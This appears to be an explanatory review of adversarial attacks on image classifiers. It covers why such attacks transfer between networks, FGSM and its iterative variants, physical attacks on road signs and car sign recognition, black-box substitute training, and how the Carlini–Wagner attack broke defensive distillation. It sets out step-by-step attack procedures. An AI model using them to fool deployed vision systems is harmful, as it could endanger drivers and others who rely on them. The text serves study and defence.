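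Large regions around the same image are likely to overlap from one network to the next, which would explain transfer but not why different networks often give an adversarial example the *same* wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because all networks trained on a task resemble one linear classifier, whose weights come out much the same whichever part of the data it learns from. They showed adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. On images that the maxout network and the other model both got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The more linear model agreed more often, as the researchers had predicted. But the RBF network still agreed far more often than chance would produce, and the researchers accept that linearity does not explain every shared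 mistake.

Results on ImageNet are harder for this account to explain. Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to each other, whereas they should have pointed roughly the same way if all five networks had resembled one linear classifier. Even so, fast-gradient images made for one network left the others with an accuracy of only 7 to 25%. When two networks were both fooled, they chose the same wrong label, out of 999 possibilities, in 13 to 40% of cases. The gradients could still have had a small shared component. With about 150,000 pixel values, the typical cosine between two random directions is below 0.003, so a cosine of, say, 0.05 would be small but much larger than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues point to the decision boundaries, which lined up closely in the slices they plotted even though the gradients did not.

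Adversarial examples transfer better between models whose gradients align, at least in small networks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes pairs of small MNIST networks trained so that their gradients were either parallel or perpendicular. Median transfer was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same tendency among independently trained models of similar design. Transfer is not inevitable, however. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which linear and quadratic models are both easy to fool, but not with the same images.

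### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the linear explanation. They agreed that the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, but pointed out that the score itself grows too, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Although the large images had fifty times as many pixels, the perturbation came to about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

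They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Every image in their toy problem has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on these images gives the left half no weight and weights the right half evenly. The shortest way to change its classification is to turn the black half grey and then nearly white, at which point a person would change their answer too. A linear classifier therefore need not have adversarial examples, however many pixels the images have.

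Tanay and Griffin think the cause is a boundary tilted too close to the data. Images hardly vary in some directions of pixel space, so a classifier can tilt its boundary in such a direction without changing its labels on real images. Suppose each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The classes lie around x₁ = 0.3 and x₁ = 0.7, and x₂ is within 0.001 of 0.5 in every image. The linear classifier z = x₁ − 0.5 separates the classes, and an image at (0.3, 0.5) is 0.2 away from its boundary. The classifier z = (x₁ − 0.5) + 20(x₂ − 0.5) is also linear and gives every image the same label, but changing x₂ by 0.01 is enough to move that image to the boundary.

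A classifier might tilt in this way because it overfits. Tanay and Griffin trained their support vector machine on the 3s and 7s with different levels of regularisation, which controls how strongly training favours a simple solution over fitting every example. They measured the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With strong regularisation, the angle was about 5% of a right angle, and changing the label required visibly altering the image towards the other digit. With weak regularisation, it was 92%, and a faint, noise-like perturbation similar to the one that fooled GoogLeNet was enough. Test error was lowest between these two levels of regularisation. For linear classifiers, proper regularisation therefore removes the most alarming adversarial examples, provided it acts on the pixels directly. Tanay and Griffin suspected that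 the same was true of deep networks but did not test it, and they admitted that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks suitably.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training stops a network's decision boundary from tilting in directions of low variance. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that their adversarially trained network learned more localised and interpretable weights.

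Both sides were partly right about the number of pixels. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) observe that weights get smaller as images grow. Training usually starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps a unit's output in the same range however many inputs it has. The aligned change then shifts the score in proportion to √n instead of n. But the ordinary score no longer grows at all, so larger images do make the network more vulnerable. The researchers tested this by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side. Vulnerability increased with √n, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

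This result is probably compatible with the experiment with enlarged digits, though the two seem to contradict each other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared as they trained with stronger regularisation, in their case adversarial training. Tanay and Griffin had used a strongly regularised classifier, and they mention that less regularisation would have given better accuracy.

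### How straight the path is

None of this settles whether trained networks are close to linear between an image and its adversarial version, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides a way to check. Many networks, including AlexNet, use units that replace negative numbers with zero. Along a straight line through the input space, such a network is exactly linear until one of these units switches on or off, and the paper's algorithm calculates every point on the line where this happens.

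The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many linear pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of measurements, the median ratio was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. Because a curve made of many short pieces can still be almost straight, they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%.

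That is hard to reconcile with a nearly linear network, though it may overstate the nonlinearity. The comparison appears to count changes in every component of the gradient, but only the component along the line determines how much the loss rises. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient alone predicted the vulnerability of CIFAR-10 networks very closely, and that penalising large gradients during training protected a network about as well as adversarial training did. Their perturbations were only about one brightness level in size, and a linear approximation is most likely to hold for changes that small. Liu and colleagues saw the approximation fail with larger steps on ImageNet. As they moved one photograph along another network's gradient, ResNet-152's classification switched between wrong and right several times.

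Measurements of adversarially trained networks also count against the claim that networks are *too* linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attack, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. If linearity caused the weakness, the robust networks should have been more curved. Some researchers still use FGSM to measure linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on altering images so that networks cannot learn usefully from them, treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network. By that measure, adversarially trained networks would count as less linear, the opposite of what the direct measurements show.

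### Networks with random weights

Montanari and Wu (2022) prove a narrower version of the linear argument in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, for networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. They take an input with n values and a Euclidean length of √n, and scale the weights so that the output is typically around 1. The gradient then also has a length of around 1, so a step of a few units along it should change the output by a few units and reverse its sign. An input of 3,072 values has a length of about 55, so such a step is a few per cent of that length, and the proportion shrinks as n grows.

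It is hard to prove that the output changes as the gradient predicts, because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. Montanari and Wu prove that it does for networks of any depth and almost any common type of unit, with a probability that approaches 1 as the input and the layers grow. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear everywhere near the input, but only if the layers are not too wide. Their proof requires near-linearity only along the gradient, which is all that a one-step attack uses. Other theorems show that adversarial examples must exist for certain distributions of data, but they don't explain why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

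The proof does not cover trained networks, and training changes the gradients greatly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training on CIFAR-10, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They suggest that away from its training examples, a network may behave much as it did when its weights were random. Later explanations are based instead on faint patterns in the data that help predict the label.

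## Attacks through a camera and on models the attacker cannot see

To use FGSM or the L-BFGS attack, an attacker needs the model's weights and exact control over its input pixels. Someone trying to fool a camera in the street usually has neither. In 2016 researchers began to drop these requirements, at first one at a time.

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images on paper, photographed them with a phone and checked whether an ImageNet classifier still misclassified them. They devised two iterative attacks for the experiment. One of these, the basic iterative method, is the forerunner of projected gradient descent, which adds a random starting point.

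### Many small steps

Where FGSM takes a single step, the basic iterative method moves each pixel by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input gradient there, then

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵏ⁾)).

The clip function moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range. Kurakin and colleagues measured the budget in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 16, a pixel that starts at 250 must stay between 234 and 255. They set α to one level and took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4, 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. That is enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its range, but few enough that the attack needs little computation.

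To get more interesting mistakes than a confusion between two breeds of dog, the researchers aimed for the class to which the network had given the lowest probability on the original image. Their iterative least-likely-class method uses the same step size, step count and clipping, but lowers the loss for that class:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(h⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where h⁽ᵏ⁾ is the gradient of the loss for the least likely label. An attack of this kind can turn a dog into an aeroplane.

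Kurakin and colleagues ran all three attacks on the classifier Inception v3, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and budgets from 2 to 128 levels. Even with a budget of 2, FGSM halved the classifier's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones, fell by about 40%. Raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. Accuracy then dropped slowly to almost zero at 128, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either.

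The iterative attacks caused more errors with less visible changes. The basic iterative method was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48, and the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

### Photographs of printed images

For the photo experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. A program then located the QR codes, corrected the perspective, cut out each image and passed it to Inception v3. The researchers did not try to adapt their attacks to printing.

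They measured the effect of the camera with what they called the destruction rate. It covers only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and is the share of these that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. If an attack fools the network on 40 images and the network labels 10 of the photographs correctly, the rate is 25%.

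The table gives the top-1 destruction rates. For each combination of attack and budget, the researchers drew 102 images at random.

| Budget (levels) | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class method reduced accuracy the most on the digital images but the least on photographs of the printed images. At a budget of 16, it cut top-1 accuracy to 1% on the digital images, but the network classified 60% of the photographs correctly, compared with 71% for photographs of the unaltered images. Under FGSM, accuracy was 36% on both the digital images and the photographs, compared with 80% on photographs of the unaltered images. Each figure comes from so few images that differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the three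 methods rank in the same order at every budget.

FGSM images survive better because their changes are coarser. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. In an iterative attack, a pixel's derivative can change sign between steps, so the pixel may go up ten times and down ten times and end where it began. The iterative attack's result depends on a combination of small differences, which printing and photographing easily disturb. Two other results support this explanation. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, applied by computer, destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative examples, whereas changes in brightness and contrast, which leave fine detail in place, destroyed less than 20% for any method.

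The second result came from repeating the photo experiment with images that had already fooled the network digitally and made it at least 80% confident in the wrong answer. As expected, the FGSM images survived better, with a destruction rate of only 5.1% at a budget of 16. But the rate for the basic iterative method rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, which surprised the researchers. High confidence seems to come from the fine adjustments that a camera removes.

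### Expectation over transformation

A phone held straight above a page is an easy case for the attacker. When the viewpoint changes, standard adversarial examples often stop working. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of viewpoint in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that

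maximises the average, over random transformations t, of log p(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)).

Here t might rotate the image, shift it, rescale it, change its brightness or add noise. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label, and the second penalises a visible change. The researchers measured the change in LAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. The constant λ balances the two terms, like the constant c in Szegedy and colleagues' attack.

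No program can average over infinitely many transformations, so the attack takes a sample at each step:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each of them to the current x′.
2. Run the results through the classifier, and backpropagate through both the classifier and the transformation to find the derivative with respect to each value in x′.
3. Average these gradients, move x′ a little way in the resulting direction, and clip it to valid colours.
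4. Repeat with new transformations.

The same procedure works for solid objects. Here x is a texture, the colour pattern wrapped around the object, and t renders the object from a random angle and distance under random lighting. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The rendering is therefore Mx + b for some matrix M, which the renderer can supply, and its derivative with respect to x is M.

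On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label, Inception v3 gave the target label to an average of 96.4% of the transformed versions. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues then added camera noise and printer colour errors to the transformations, made two objects on a colour 3D printer, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labelled their turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled their baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered copies of both objects correctly.

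The more kinds of transformation an example has to survive, the larger the perturbation must be. In the simulations, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for solid objects as for flat images. The attack was also white-box, and the attacker made the whole object, which is rarely possible with things already in the street.

### Road signs and eyeglass frames

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered existing objects, mainly stop signs. Their optimisation resembles expectation over transformation, but they doubted that synthetic transformations capture all outdoor conditions. They therefore included real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles. A mask limits the perturbation to a few patches. To decide where to place it, they first let the attack change any part of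 the sign, with a penalty that favours altering few pixels, and looked at where the changes were concentrated. They then optimised again with stickers in those places.

The black and white stickers were visible, but the researchers shaped them to pass for graffiti or street art. On a real stop sign, one set caused a classifier of 17 common American signs to label it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions. In video from a car driving at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Some margins were narrow. From five feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, the classifier assigned a probability of 0.39 to the speed limit sign and 0.30 to the stop sign.

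Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves, so they had its weights, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they added some randomness to the cropping, the success rate for the target label fell to 70%, although the classifier still gave a wrong label 90% of the time. In a car, a detector has to find the sign in the scene before a classifier can label it, and these experiments included no detector.

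Eykholt and colleagues borrowed one part of their method, a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce, from Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who in 2016 had printed adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. Kurakin and colleagues, whose own attack makes small changes across the whole image, point out that the eyeglass attack can make large changes but only to the pixels on the frames. The eyeglass attack worked, though Eykholt and colleagues note that the pose, distance and lighting hardly varied in the tests.

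### Training a substitute

All these attacks relied on the gradients of a known model. To show that the attacker can do without the victim's weights, Kurakin and colleagues held some of their printouts in front of a phone app that ran a different classifier, and it mislabelled them too. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked out a systematic method for an attacker who can only send images to a model and read the label that comes back:

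1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Get the target model's label for each one, and train a network of one's own, the substitute, on these labels.
3. For each image, compute how the substitute's score for that label changes with each pixel. Move every pixel a fixed step in the direction of the derivative's sign, and add the result to the set as a new image.
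4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The set doubles each time.
5. Run FGSM on the substitute, and send the adversarial images to the target.

Step 3 concentrates the queries where the model's output changes fastest, which is where the attacker most needs the labels. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

They tried the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. They uploaded MNIST and got access to a classifier that was 95% accurate, but no information about its design. As the attacker, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images over six rounds. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial images made to fool the substitute. The rate was 84.2% when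 the attack started from 150 MNIST test images instead. Evidently a substitute doesn't have to be accurate as long as its decision boundaries are close enough to the target's. Similar services from Amazon and Google misclassified 96.2% and 88.9% of adversarial images after only 800 queries each.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. The perturbation was 0.3 per pixel, or 76 brightness levels, and the Amazon model was a form of logistic regression, which has little capacity to resist such attacks. The researchers had also trained all three target models themselves, on handwritten digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes Google's Prediction API, which was trained on the user's own data, from Cloud Vision, a ready-made image classifier trained on large amounts of Google's data. The experiments on the three models showed that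 an attacker needs neither the weights nor the training data, but none of the targets was an image classifier that a company had built for its own use.

Substitutes also get around some defences. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM on the network's own gradients fooled it 10.1% of the time, but adversarial images from an undefended substitute fooled it 38.5% of the time. The researchers named the cause of this gap gradient masking. The gap is much wider than the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

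### Transfer between large models

Liu and colleagues used photographs instead of digits and made no queries to the networks they were trying to fool. They used an optimiser to perturb images against one of five ImageNet networks, then tested those images on the other four. Perturbations of less than two brightness levels fooled the attacked network but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, the other networks classified only 5 to 39% of the images correctly. When the attacker chose a target label, however, no other network gave that label to more than 4% of the images.

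The researchers reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. They averaged the probabilities of four networks and optimised the image against that average, then tested it on the fifth:

minimise −log(¼p₁ + ¼p₂ + ¼p₃ + ¼p₄),

where each p is one network's probability for the target label. The fifth network now gave the chosen label to between 11 and 46% of the images, depending on which network they had left out. In the untargeted version, it classified no more than 6% correctly, with a smaller perturbation than before. The targeted images needed a change of about 30 levels on average, which is far more than the 8/255 budget allows.

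Liu and colleagues also submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose training data, design and list of labels they did not know. Of 100 targeted images made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the intended one. For images made with a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were unrelated or close. This test is better evidence about commercial systems than the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, because Clarifai had trained its classifier for its own customers.

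The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. According to Liu and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images. These universal perturbations also transfer between ImageNet networks, at least when the attacker accepts any wrong answer. This makes an attack much more practical, because the attacker can compute the perturbation in advance on another model and add it to pictures without further computation. The approach resembles expectation over transformation, but averages over images instead of viewpoints.

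### Tests on commercial cars

Critics have objected since at least 2017 that such demonstrations exaggerate the danger. That year, Lu and colleagues reported that altered road signs did not fool the detectors they tested, and told readers there was no need to worry. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack could fool detectors too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently fooling the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving. Each result came from very few systems, so they could not show how vulnerable cars are in general.

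The largest test so far largely supports the critics. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from major brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two publicly available detectors. Using stop signs and 25 mph signs, they tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, driving past the altered sign three times for each. In 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

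One reason may be that cars store what they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign when they passed the place where it had been. To hide a sign, an attacker must succeed at every moment of the approach, but to make the car register a sign that isn't there, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the car has five chances to detect a sign and the attack works half the time at each, the chance of hiding a real sign is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the chance of producing a false one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Averaging over frames, as the older papers did, would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' attack in this way, with full access to the detector, it dropped from 56.8% to 6.6%.

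Stored detections cannot fully explain the results, because the one car that did not store them resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did store them. The test took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed a camera has six times as long to detect a sign as at 30 mph, which makes hiding one harder, so the attacks might do somewhat better on a real road. Even so, fooling a detector is often not enough to change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still leave a complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control, unaffected.

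False signs are a more serious problem, as the calculation suggests. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign recognisers classify as a particular road sign. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. Ma and colleagues agree with the critics that the older methods' pixel-by-pixel perturbations look suspicious and fit the attacker's own model too closely to transfer well. Their result shows that attackers can fool current commercial systems without access to their weights. It is weak evidence about attacks limited to small changes to an existing picture, because the new patterns are not limited in this way.

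Evidence on other deployed cameras is thinner. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was* (2026) describes a demonstration at a hacking conference in August 2026. The security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota covered in a computer-generated pattern past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates and identify vehicles. The camera recorded the Toyota but apparently did not classify it as a car. Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand, but this was a single public trial, and any passing driver would notice the pattern.

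## The Carlini–Wagner attack and the failure of defensive distillation

Adversarial training with FGSM protected networks against FGSM, but later attacks showed that it protected them against little else. In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which needs no adversarial examples, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defence cut the success rate of a strong attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. The following summer, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, broke it twice, the second time with an attack that succeeded on every image they tried.

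### Temperature and soft labels

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A small network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns, and often ends up about as accurate. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same design, since they wanted robustness and not a smaller model. The method adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …),

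where the z's are the logits. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, which turned the logits 2, 1 and −1 of the earlier example into probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At T = 100 the same logits give 0.338, 0.334 and 0.328. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
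3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, using the soft labels and the same temperature.
4. Discard the first network, and set the temperature of the second back to 1 when it classifies new images.

Papernot and colleagues argued that ordinary labels train a network to be completely confident even about a 7 that looks like a 1. They argued that soft labels should keep the network from fitting the training images too tightly, because they also show which classes resemble each other. They also derived how fast each probability changes with each pixel, and found that for fixed logits the rate falls as T rises. They expected the second network to keep this low sensitivity after its temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

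### The apparent success

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested the defence with their own saliency-map attack, which they had introduced shortly before in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each pair of pixels, it computes how much brightening them would raise the network's output for the target class and how much it would lower the combined output for all other classes. It multiplies the two numbers, sets the pair with the largest product to full brightness, and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average.

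To test defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values per attempt. The table shows the share of the 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
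| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature, but the gradients used by the attack almost disappeared. At T = 100 their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also reduced the success rate of FGSM on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, from 88% to less than 1.5%.

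The row for T = 1 does not fit their explanation well. A network trained at that temperature also learns from soft labels, yet it was almost as easy to fool as an undefended one, so the protection against the attack came from the higher temperature.

### Why the older attacks failed

A softmax at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large to compensate. Papernot and colleagues had assumed in their derivation that the logits stay fixed. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits.

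Suppose distillation turns logits of 2, 1 and −1 into 200, 100 and −100. At T = 1, the probability of the second class is about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and that of the third is about 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit numbers these programs use lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the third probability rounds to exactly 0. The first rounds to exactly 1.

As a class's probability approaches zero, so does its slope with respect to the class's logit. In the ordinary network, small increases in the second class's logit raise its probability by about 0.19 per unit. In the distilled network, they raise it by 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ per unit. The distilled network's logits respond about 100 times as strongly to each pixel, but that is far too little to make up the difference. If the first class is correct, the loss is −ln 1 = 0, and the computed gradient is also zero. The sign of zero is zero,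 so FGSM returns the original image.

An attack can still reach the wrong classes, because dividing all the logits by 100 restores the original probabilities without changing which class comes first. In July 2016, days before Papernot and McDaniel reported on FGSM, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used this to repair the saliency-map attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, though they had tuned it for the distilled network.

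Vanishing gradients do not explain every failure. The saliency-map attack fails on distilled networks even when it uses the logits directly, although the logits' gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner blame the way it weighs all logits equally. It may reject a useful pixel because the pixel also raises the logit of a class that the network has no chance of predicting, and they think larger logits make this worse. Larger logits can't be the whole reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 would not change which pair of pixels has the largest product. Dividing the logits by T does not make FGSM work on these networks either, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why.

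### Building a stronger attack

In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner published the attack that now carries their names. Like Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack, it searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t, and it combines the two aims in one sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The function f has to fall as the image gets closer to the target label. The obvious choice is the cross-entropy loss for that label, which Szegedy and colleagues had used. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and chose one that skips the softmax:

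f(x′) = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ).

If t is the second class, f is 1 for the logits 2, 1 and −1, and 100 for the logits 200, 100 and −100. In both cases f falls by 1 for each unit added to the target's logit, so large logits do not make the gradient vanish.

The constant κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and from then on the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 40, f keeps falling until the target leads by 40. Cross-entropy, by contrast, can always fall further if the network becomes more confident, so the optimiser tends to find images that are strongly misclassified but far from the original.

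In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the average perturbation was about 25% longer with cross-entropy (4.35) than with the logit objective (3.47). This gap is smaller than they claim when they write that the choice of objective makes a threefold difference to the distortion and that cross-entropy is the worst. Three other objectives, all based on the softmax probabilities, often found no adversarial example at all.

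The limits on the pixels need separate treatment. An attacker could clip each pixel back into its range after every step, as the basic iterative method does, but this can upset optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and let the optimiser change w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.982, and no value of w gives an invalid pixel. The problem now has no constraints, and Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, can solve it.

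The attacker still has to choose c. Because c multiplies f here, as in Tabacof and Valle's version of the L-BFGS attack, the attacker wants the smallest value that works. Carlini and Wagner searched for it by running Adam for 10,000 steps with each value they tried.

The attack produces pixel values that are not whole brightness levels, so the last step is to round them. Earlier attacks made such large changes that rounding hardly mattered. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes smaller changes, which rounding can undo, and Carlini and Wagner sometimes had to adjust pixels one at a time afterwards to make the attack work again. They counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Attacks on speech recognisers later used the same construction, a distance plus a weighted objective.

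### Versions for the other two norms

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack works by elimination:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack with all pixels free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the derivative of f at the adversarial image. This estimates how much the pixel contributed.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, until the ℓ2 attack fails. The last successful image is the result.

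The saliency-map attack instead starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it. Carlini and Wagner think elimination works better because a complete adversarial image shows which pixels didn't need to change, whereas adding pixels requires guessing early which ones will be useful.

The ℓ∞ norm causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the optimiser reduces only the first. On the next step the second may be the larger, and the search goes back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ, equal to the excess. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current image. It stops when it can no longer get them all below τ.

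### Comparison with earlier attacks

For the ℓ2 norm, the main rival was DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which builds on the formula for the shortest path to a linear classifier's boundary. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and moves the image to the nearest boundary with another class. Since the network is not linear, it repeats this from the new point until the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. Its perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were typically about a fifth as long as FGSM's. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations with an average length of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, which cannot aim at a chosen label. For the ℓ0 norm, with random target labels on MNIST, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency-map attack changed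 45 and 56. Their attack also succeeded every time on ImageNet, where the saliency-map attack always failed.

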